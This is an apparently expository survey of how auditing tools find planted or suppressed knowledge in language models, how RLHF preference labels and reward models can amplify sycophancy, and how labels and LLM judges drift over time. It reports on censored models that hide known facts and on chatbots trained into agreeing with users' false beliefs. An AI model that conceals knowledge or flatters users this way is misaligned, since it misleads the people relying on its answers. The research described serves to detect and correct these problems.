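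A description has limited room, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that later training replaces information useful to an auditor with information that does more to rebuild the activation. Reconstruction therefore seems to be a bad way to decide when to stop training, although it seems to work well for teaching a model to read activations. A developer who kept the version with the highest FVE could end up with a worse auditing tool.

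For hints, they offer a different explanation: the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results make this less likely. In a similar test on two other models, a simple linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information.

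### From planted answers to unplanted ones

A method that finds a planted secret may still miss what a model learned without anyone planting it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) used a single round of training to plant its secrets, and it warns that secrets that arise more naturally may be spread more widely through the network and so be harder to find.

There is good evidence that planting can make the job too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models, each trained on a narrow topic. It ran each model and its original on random web text and averaged the difference between their activations on the first few tokens. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, yet the words that best matched its difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent with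 this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but sometimes made the intended behaviour harder to train in.

Planting a quirk can also make a method look worse than it is. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which had planted three harmless quirks with several training methods. The logit lens, which converts an activation directly into the words it most favours, revealed the quirk more often in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their ability to chat (0.61). So a method might fail to find a quirk only because training damaged the model. The paper recommends checking that the model is still like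 the original apart from the quirk, and blending its parameters back towards the original's if it isn't.

Once that check is done, planted answers are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't find a planted secret in a model that otherwise works normally, there is little reason to trust it on natural secrets, which are probably harder to find. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on natural secrets. In tests on surprising behaviour that nobody had planted, Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs did not help observers predict the effects of prompt edits.

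Some unplanted behaviour has a known answer, such as the faulty training examples behind the Russian replies or the ages and dates in the latent-knowledge test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran, 2026) uses Chinese models that their developers trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they contain the correct information but usually don't give it. Giving the models a few example answers first and training them on general examples of honesty were among the most reliable ways to get true answers. The strongest techniques also worked on larger models.

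This test is more realistic than one that uses a secret word, because the suppression comes from a developer's own training rather than an experiment. But it only tests whether a method can draw out a fact that researchers can look up elsewhere. They have no such reference for checking whether the method correctly explains how the model suppresses that fact.

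## What preference labels measure when they train reward models

Preference labels often can't be checked against an independent fact. In the example of the two answers about getting red wine out of a carpet, the annotator picked the second. If she was judging which method removes the stain, a test could prove her wrong. If she was choosing the answer she would rather get, no test could, because her preferring it is what makes it the preferred answer. Developers usually ask which answer is "better" or "more helpful", which could mean either, and they train on the choices in the same way whichever question she was answering.

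Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on such choices, then trains a chatbot on the reward model's scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone rarely have a single correct version.

### From choices to scores

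The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the predictions, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the score represents whatever aspects of the answers the annotators were using. If they tended to pick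 the longer answer, the score partly measures length.

Suppose 60% of choices favour A. Solving the formula for the gap gives $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. But at least three different groups of annotators could produce that 60%:

| Annotators | Two different people disagree | One person disagrees with herself when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly to A and picks it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
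| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A and 80% don't care and pick at random | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The reward model learns a score gap of 0.41 in every case, so nobody can tell from the scores whether people are unsure or firmly divided. The difference matters to a developer because giving everyone answer A does little harm if people slightly prefer it or don't care, but if they are firmly divided, 40% of users will always get the answer they reject.

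Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no test based on anonymous forced choices can separate such cases, however many choices it uses. They also proved that two changes to the task are enough to separate them. Asking the same people again measures firm division, because the difference between the table's first two columns is exactly half the variance in annotators' personal leanings (where always picking A is 1 and always picking B is −1). Letting people decline to choose measures how many have no preference. The proof for repeated questions assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, an assumption that fails if the annotator remembers her first answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated annotators.

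A forced choice also hides whether both answers were acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants rated answers one at a time. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers and three raters. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of raters. For example, the paper treats both "1957" and "1963" as reasonable dates for Malaysia's independence, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. A method that keeps only the preferred answer would discard one of these dates.

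The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared points of view than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern in about 80% of prompts. Even so, an answer rejected in a forced choice may still be acceptable.

### The case for preferences, and people who have none

The best argument for using preferences as the standard is that helpfulness means helpfulness to people. If nearly everyone who asks for a condolence message prefers the shorter of two drafts, it is hard to see what could make the longer one more helpful. Even if the longer draft follows an expert's rules for good letter-writing, those rules are only worth following if people like the results.

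Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept much of this. They expect the approach to work when annotators understand the question in the same way, already have stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort them. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. Even someone who picks A in only 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They object that some responses don't express any preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may give an unrelated answer to the same question months later.

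Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in RLHF data using PRISM, a collection of conversations that people rated from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of the cases as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no preference to report, and another 32% as *constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

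These percentages describe 44 cases chosen for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in preference data. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of whether an exchange gives people anything to have a preference about. Still, the three ratings of "Hi there!" are very unlikely to measure anything that a chatbot should learn.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, random answers apparently didn't cancel out, which makes them a bigger problem. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room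 to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

Annotators can each rate consistently and still be rating different qualities. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could repeat their own ratings a year later and be reporting a real preference, but a reward model that averages their ratings measures none of the three qualities.

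The argument from helpfulness therefore supports a narrower claim than developers need. If an annotator has a preference and understood the question, her choice can settle which answer is better for her, but it doesn't settle whether the stain comes out or what other people would prefer.

### Experts and crowd workers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested how much the labels depend on whom a developer hires. Its main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each labelled by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so their "majority" label often depended on the rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and crowd workers still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these, and they differed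 on 23.6% when Jha also counted cases where only one group called a tie.

Disagreement like this could arise even if experts had the same preferences as the other annotators. Suppose all four annotators come from the same population, and each has an 80% chance of choosing A. Leaving ties aside, the two pairs would pick opposite winners on about 11% of the comparisons where each pair agrees internally. So the 9.2% shows that hiring two other people can reverse a unanimous label from two annotators, but not how much of the reversal is due to expertise. Shuffling the annotators between the groups and recounting would help separate the effect of expertise from chance.

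Rankings of the models were much more stable. Experts and crowd workers put the six models in the same order, because reversals in opposite directions largely cancel when each model's wins are averaged. Jha warns against relying much on this agreement. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and the two closest models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimated probability that at least one would change rank is 0.86, and with twenty it is almost 1.

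Those estimates assume that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and Jha could check this on only six models. A second dataset gave similar results, with 8.5% reversals and no change in the ranking, but it had only 246 usable comparisons and also covered six models.

Jha then asked three LLM judges to compare the MultiPref answers. All three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A judge's reported rate of agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which humans were asked. Jha suggests that the judges' own training may have relied on crowd workers' preferences, but could not test this. Three models from two companies are also too few to generalise from, and the judges were unreliable, since swapping the order of the two answers reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

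Reward models train on individual comparisons, not rankings, so the stable rankings do little to protect them. Jha expects the choice of annotators to affect reward models too, but tested only judges.

### A small bias grows in training

Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random errors but not errors in the same direction, which training can enlarge. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

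Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Some of the chatbot's possible answers agree and others correct the mistake. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, perhaps because it seems friendlier or because they believe the same thing, it gets a score 0.41 higher. Training then shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring answers while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

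$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes for reward.

If the original chatbot agreed with the mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.41 more than every correction, the trained chatbot will agree 39% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 76% at $\beta = 5$ and 96% at $\beta = 10$. At the highest of these values, the annotators' slight preference for agreeing has become something the chatbot does almost every time. A chatbot that almost never agreed with the mistake before training would change much less at moderate values of $\beta$.

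A majority for agreeing isn't always enough to start this process. Whether light training makes the chatbot more sycophantic depends on the log-odds of the agreeing answer winning, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, it wins 54% overall. Yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so light training would make the chatbot less sycophantic.

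Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several ordinary replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

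The experiment supports the claim that training enlarges a bias in the reward model. It doesn't show that the bias came from annotators, because a reward model can also learn badly from good labels. To argue that it did, Shapira and colleagues rely on their mathematics and on an earlier finding that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. They suggest checking whether the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

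They also derive a correction that lowers the reward for agreeing with false beliefs just enough that training doesn't increase such agreement. The correction requires a reliable way to detect this agreement, and they have not yet used it to train a chatbot.

Replacing human annotators may not remove the bias toward sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a reason to use feedback from written rules or other models instead. But *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the choices of a Gemma model that was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and the reward model rewarded sycophancy even though those principles explicitly discourage it. The same paper proposes fixing the sign of sycophancy's effect in advance, so that it can only lower the score.

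### Giving each answer a spread

If a single score can't represent disagreement, one remedy is to predict two numbers for each answer: an average score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which is larger when people's reactions vary more. The probability of preferring A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal distribution. A 60% preference for A could mean a gap of 0.36 with both standard deviations at 1, or a gap of 3.6 with both at 10. Multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by the same number never changes the probabilities, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale.

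Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this with two extra labels for each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 50% chance of clearing the high bar, its average must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If its chance of clearing the low bar is 69% instead, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues proved that two bars are enough to determine the average and standard deviation.

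The results were mostly good. They trained small Llama reward models on four datasets with split votes, including MultiPref. With MultiPref, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model was right on 71.7% of pairs in RewardBench, a standard test, and a model with bars set by an LLM judge was right on 80.4%. On a second test, PPE-P, the model with bars did slightly worse than the ordinary one (58.2% against 59.3%). A model that predicted a spread without the extra labels did about as well as an ordinary one, so the improvement seems to come from the extra labels. Choosing answers by a pessimistic estimate, which marks down answers with a large spread, also worked better than choosing by the average.

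But the extra labels came from other reward models and LLM judges, not from people. Some of the improvement may just be a small model learning from the judgement of stronger ones, and the chatbot experiments used another reward model to measure quality. The spread also doesn't solve the original problem, because an answer people firmly disagree about can have the same $s$ as one everyone is unsure about. Telling them apart still requires asking the same people again.

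### Quality or the labellers' habits

Developers often test a reward model on human choices held out from its training. This is a poor test of whether the model has learned quality, because the held-out choices come from the same annotators, who have the same habits. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) show how strong such habits can be in *What's in My Human Feedback?*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets, had a language model describe the resulting features, and checked which features predicted people's choices after accounting for answer length.

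On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots' answers, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31. Many of those refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. A reward model trained on these votes was right on only 8.9% of the safety questions in a later version of RewardBench, where guessing would score 25%. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 comparisons where the preference against refusals was strongest raised its score to 46.2%. So a reward model could predict LMArena users' votes well and still be bad at recognising safe answers.

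Testing on another group's choices helps, since some habits differ between groups. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes helped answers win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt them in a dataset Anthropic collected from paid annotators. A preference that holds across groups is more likely to reflect quality, though all the groups could overvalue confident or flattering answers. The choice of topics can also mislead. In another dataset, answers that stressed sustainability did 34 points worse, apparently because it was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might wrongly learn to penalize such answers even where sustainability is relevant.

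Better evidence of a suspected habit comes from changing only the feature that would trigger it. *From Constitutions to Control* compares the ratings of identical content when the user says he likes it and when he says he doesn't. A reward model that measures the quality of the content should give both versions the same score on average. Researchers could do the same with formatting, or with the style of a particular chatbot, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour styles that were common in their training data. When someone can check an answer's results, such as whether a stain comes out or code runs, the scores should also match those results, even when annotators' preferences don't.

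A reward model can pass all these tests and still cause problems when it is used to train a chatbot. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that included a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, falling from 204 to 170 tokens on average. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither changed when the model was trained without the penalty. The penalty apparently led the model to replace long answers with expressions of confidence, which the reward model also favoured.

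Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can rule this out, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer, because the outcome also depends on which answers the chatbot produces after training. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two chatbots, or to select their answers, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Correctness should improve, and no new habit should appear. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all of this evidence, and even a full set of results would cover only the habits that the testers thought to measure.

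## How labels change over time and with context

Label drift is a change in the label that the same item would receive, over time or from one context to another. For example, an annotator who allowed the comment "Nice try, grandpa" in 2023 might flag it today. She might also have flagged it in 2023 if she had read it after twenty friendly comments instead of twenty vicious ones. Developers can keep using preference labels and test-set labels for years, which assumes that people would still label the items the same way.

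### Four reasons for a lower score

Suppose the comment model flags every open insult and lets everything else through. A test set of 1,000 comments contains 200 open insults, 100 veiled ones like "I'm sure you did your best, as always", and 700 harmless comments. Annotators label all the open insults and 20 of the veiled ones as abusive. The model is wrong about those 20, so its accuracy is 98%.

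A year later, the team tests the same model on 1,000 new comments and gets 94%. Any one of these changes would be enough:

| What changed | Example | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of items | There are now 300 veiled insults and fewer open ones. Annotators still call 20% of the veiled ones abusive. | 60 |
| The meaning of the category | The site's rules now count jokes about age as abuse, which adds 40 comments that used to be acceptable. | 60 |
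| The annotators' threshold | The same annotators, under the same rules, now call 60 of the 100 veiled insults abusive. | 60 |
| The annotator | A new team also calls 40 blunt criticisms of politicians abusive. | 60 |

Each change adds 40 errors, so the accuracy figure can't show which one occurred. If only the mix of comments has changed, the labels haven't drifted, because annotators would still label each comment as they did before. In that case, the lower score correctly shows that the model performs worse on the comments people now write.

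LLM judges can become less accurate when the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by older models, then tested them on answers by newer, stronger models. On hard maths problems, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across nine combinations of judge and training method. The problems have known solutions, so changes in the labels can't explain the fall. Judges trained on the newer models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers.

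### When examples become rare

A change in the mix of examples can also shift people's thresholds for applying a label. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For about half of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students saw a constant mix, and their judgments hardly changed.

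As blue dots became rarer, students called more of the ambiguous dots blue, even when Levari and colleagues warned them of the change, or asked for consistent answers and offered $10 to the five most consistent students. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. More complex judgements shifted in the same way. As threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more ambiguous proposals.

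A similar shift could happen at a news site whose model removes most open abuse before annotators see it. The annotators might start to flag milder comments, although neither the rules nor the people had changed. The shift could also go the other way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that many studies, mostly on visual search, found that people become *less* willing to call an ambiguous item a target when targets are rare. A team therefore has to measure the shift in its own task.

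These experiments show that a label can depend on what else the annotator has been looking at. The later labels weren't necessarily mistakes, since a dot halfway between purple and blue has no objectively correct label.

### Criteria that change during grading

Annotators can also change what they mean by a category as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic graders. Most of them graded a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people or organisations from tweets.

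Two participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues had a rule that the names picked out must be proper nouns, and at first they failed any answer with an exception. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that *most* of the names were proper nouns. Other participants wanted to add rules when they saw new kinds of mistakes. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but they work out their criteria partly by grading.

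Another participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistency is normally a good sign in labels, but here it hid the fact that the participant had changed their mind.

The study was small, and the participants spent at most 40 minutes on a task that was usually new to them. People who have graded the same kind of answer for months may have more settled criteria. Still, a team shouldn't treat its first few dozen grades as a reference standard until the graders have rechecked them using their final criteria.

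### Asking the same people again

Having a person label the same items twice shows how much their labels change. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in written dialogues. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

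The annotators assigned almost the same number of labels both times (1,821 and 1,816), but on average they repeated only 65% of a technique's original labels. Their agreement with their own earlier labels, corrected for chance, was only 0.44. The total for the technique "liking" fell by 25%, while the total for another technique, "labeling", rose by 46%. Random inconsistency would have left each total roughly unchanged, so at least part of the change was probably because the annotators had come to understand the categories differently.

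Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators were learning. When the researchers gave a language model 30 example dialogues, its answers matched the main round's labels slightly better if the examples had labels from the final round instead of the first (0.536 against 0.521). This is weak evidence that the later labels were more accurate. The annotators had a session to clear up questions after the first round, so the main and final rounds might match better simply because both came after that session.

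The time between annotators' labels may also affect how well they agree. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.98) on tweets that all annotators labelled within a minute of each other, but a kappa of 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last label. The long gaps were concentrated in later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so fatigue or harder tweets could explain some of the difference.

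### Annotators who use AI tools

An annotator can also start using a language model without telling anyone. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers they studied used language models for writing tasks. If the same happens in labelling, a team comparing labels from two different years may unknowingly be comparing human labels with a language model's.

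In Shvets's study, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task twice, at gaps of five weeks to ten months. The expert put the boundaries in similar places each time (kappa 0.47 to 0.73) but often changed the labels (kappa 0.17 to 0.29). Three language models repeated their labels much more consistently (kappa 0.50 to 0.85). Shvets therefore proposes treating suspiciously stable labels as a possible sign that a model produced them.

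The evidence is too limited for a reliable test because there was only one human reader, and the models repeated the task almost at once instead of months later. On one myth, the gap in stability between boundaries and labels was about as large for one model as for the human.

In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert corrected a program's grammatical analyses of medieval Latin and checked for drift by comparing the analyses of 64 word sequences that had come up in different rounds. The comparison can show that the final labels are stable, but some of that stability might come from the program if it suggests the same analysis each time.

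### Replacing an LLM judge

Developers replace LLM judges far more often than they replace a whole team of annotators. In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested what this does to scores when the answers being judged stay fixed. They ran four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets with human labels. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 judge with the largest had very different effects:

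| Dataset | Agreement with human labels, smallest judge | Largest judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% |

The last of these drops could be due to chance, because that dataset has only 200 examples. Among the model upgrades, only the smallest Qwen3 step gave a statistically reliable gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. The newest MiniMax judge still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Yang and colleagues conclude that when a score changes after a judge is replaced, one can't tell from accuracy alone whether the new judge is more capable or just has different biases.

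A stable average can also hide changes in individual scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score for proposal $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w^\top z(x) + b\big),$$

where $z(x)$ contains the judge's assessments of soundness, novelty and so on, $w$ is the weight of each, $b$ is general leniency, and $g$ turns the result into a score. Each part can change in a new version, and each change needs a different response:

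- If only $b$ changes, the order of the proposals stays the same, and the team can adjust the scores.
- If $w$ changes, some proposals swap places. No adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order, so the team has to rescore the proposals or keep the old judge.
- If $g$ becomes nearly flat, almost everything gets the same score, and the team shouldn't use the new judge.

The new Qwen version mainly gave higher scores, while the new Gemma version ranked the proposals differently. The new Mistral version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each. Between 37% and 59% of the top 30% changed when a new version took over. Some of this would have happened anyway, because judges don't give identical scores twice. Compared with rescoring by the same version, switching to the new one increased the share that changed by 12 percentage points for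 Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

The choice of numerical scale can change the scores a judge gives. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) kept the judge, answers and criteria fixed and changed only the scale. The scores differed even after conversion to a common range.

### One neuron, several names

The label for part of a model can also depend on context, even if the model and the annotators stay the same. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels included descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

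Each set would support a convincing name for this neuron, and the neuron was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that strongly activated a neuron, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets. But across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random combinations of neurons produced patterns about as often as single neurons did, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

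A neuron in BERT can respond to one thing in Quora questions and another in novels, partly because each dataset produces activations in its own region of the model's activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. "Song meanings" may describe the neuron fairly on the Quora questions, but it is wrong as a general label for it.

The invented "insults" feature could mislead people in the same way. On a support forum for gay men, where insults are rare, nearly all the comments that activate it most might mention being gay. A researcher who saw only that forum could reasonably name it "gay identity", and the name would predict the feature's activations well on new comments from the same forum. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. A feature's name should also come with a record of the texts used to choose it, since the name may not fit other texts. SAE features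 may be less prone to this problem than BERT's neurons, but that needs testing.

### Keeping old labels or writing new ones

A team that suspects drift could freeze its old labels. If it tests two models against the same labels on the same items, drift can't explain the difference between their scores, which is a strong reason to keep the labels in a long-running benchmark unchanged. But a model that scores higher against labels from 2023 might only be better at matching what people thought in 2023.

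Relabelling keeps the test relevant, but new scores can no longer be compared with earlier ones. Whether it is worth doing depends on the claim being tested. If a label is evidence of a fact, such as a tumour on a scan, time alone is no reason to change it, though better evidence would be. But if the claim is about what readers find insulting now, the old labels don't test it, because they record what readers found insulting in the past.

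The team can avoid part of this trade-off by keeping both sets of labels and saving every model's answers. It can then score old and new models against either set, even after an old model is no longer available. The remaining problem is the work of relabelling everything.

### Anchor items

A cheaper option is to relabel only a fixed sample, known as anchor items. The team saves the original labels and the old model's answers for these items. At intervals, it mixes them into the annotators' ordinary work without marking them. Let $A(m,l)$ be the accuracy of model $m$'s answers on the anchors, measured against labels $l$. With 0 for the old model and labels and 1 for the new ones, the change in accuracy splits into two parts:

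$$A(m_1,l_1)-A(m_0,l_0)=\underbrace{A(m_1,l_1)-A(m_0,l_1)}_{\text{change in the model}}+\underbrace{A(m_0,l_1)-A(m_0,l_0)}_{\text{change in the labels}}.$$

Suppose the old model scored 90% against the old labels, and the new model scores 88% against the new ones. If the old model's saved answers score 84% against the new labels, the new model is four points better by today's standard. Its score is two points below the original 90% because the change in labels lowered the old model's score by six points. Against the old labels, the new model might be only one point better, so the size of the improvement depends on which labels the team uses.

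Anchors can also reveal changes in an LLM judge. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. Changes in the product being monitored can't affect these items, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected a change of judge version in all 60 runs. It also correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter prompt had made the product look worse. But if alarms for the product and the judge go off close together, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss a simultaneous decline in the product. And since the human labels stay fixed, it can't detect a change in what people want.

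In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists to rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each scientist also rated one unchanged idea in both rounds, so that the researchers could measure changes in judgement. After the first round, the researchers adjusted their AI system to match the scientists' ratings, and its ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale in the second round. But ratings of the unchanged ideas rose by 0.44 points. After correcting for this, the researchers found no improvement in the system's ideas.

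The correction shows why a comparison needs anchors, but one anchor per person is too few. A single scientist's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency, and the average rise of 0.44 was not statistically significant. The corrected change was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so the original gain of 0.29 could still have been real.

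Anchors can also be unrepresentative. Gemma's new version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on Zhang and Yang's anchors, but only 0.11 stricter on a wider set of proposals, a difference that could have been due to chance. Old anchors also won't contain newly invented slurs. Annotators who recognise an anchor may repeat their earlier label to be consistent, as one of Shankar and colleagues' participants did, which would hide any drift.

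A clear change in the anchors' labels could come from a change in the category's meaning, the annotators' threshold or the annotators themselves. To check whether new staff caused it, a team can have old and new annotators label the anchors in the same week. To check whether the threshold moved, it can show the anchors among the same mix of comments as in the first round. If the original labels return, the recent mix had probably moved the threshold. If they don't, the team can ask annotators for their reasons, which may show that they now understand "abusive" differently.

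## When the model contradicts the label and may be right

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 100 of them. A model that answers every question correctly contradicts the key on those 100 and scores 90%, while a model that reproduces the whole key, including its mistakes, scores 100%.

A model can be right when it contradicts a label only if the label is evidence of a fact, such as a tumour on a scan, rather than a report of the annotator's reaction. Wrong labels can also count against a correct explanation. In work by Klotz and colleagues, an annotator's mistake about a striped bird counted against the "striped breast" feature.

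### Correcting a score for imperfect graders

Graders can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the score that results as

$$r = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's true accuracy, $s$ is the share of its right answers that graders accept, $\alpha$ is the share of its wrong answers that they accept, and $r$ is the share they accept overall. Solving for the true accuracy gives

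$$\theta = \frac{r-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

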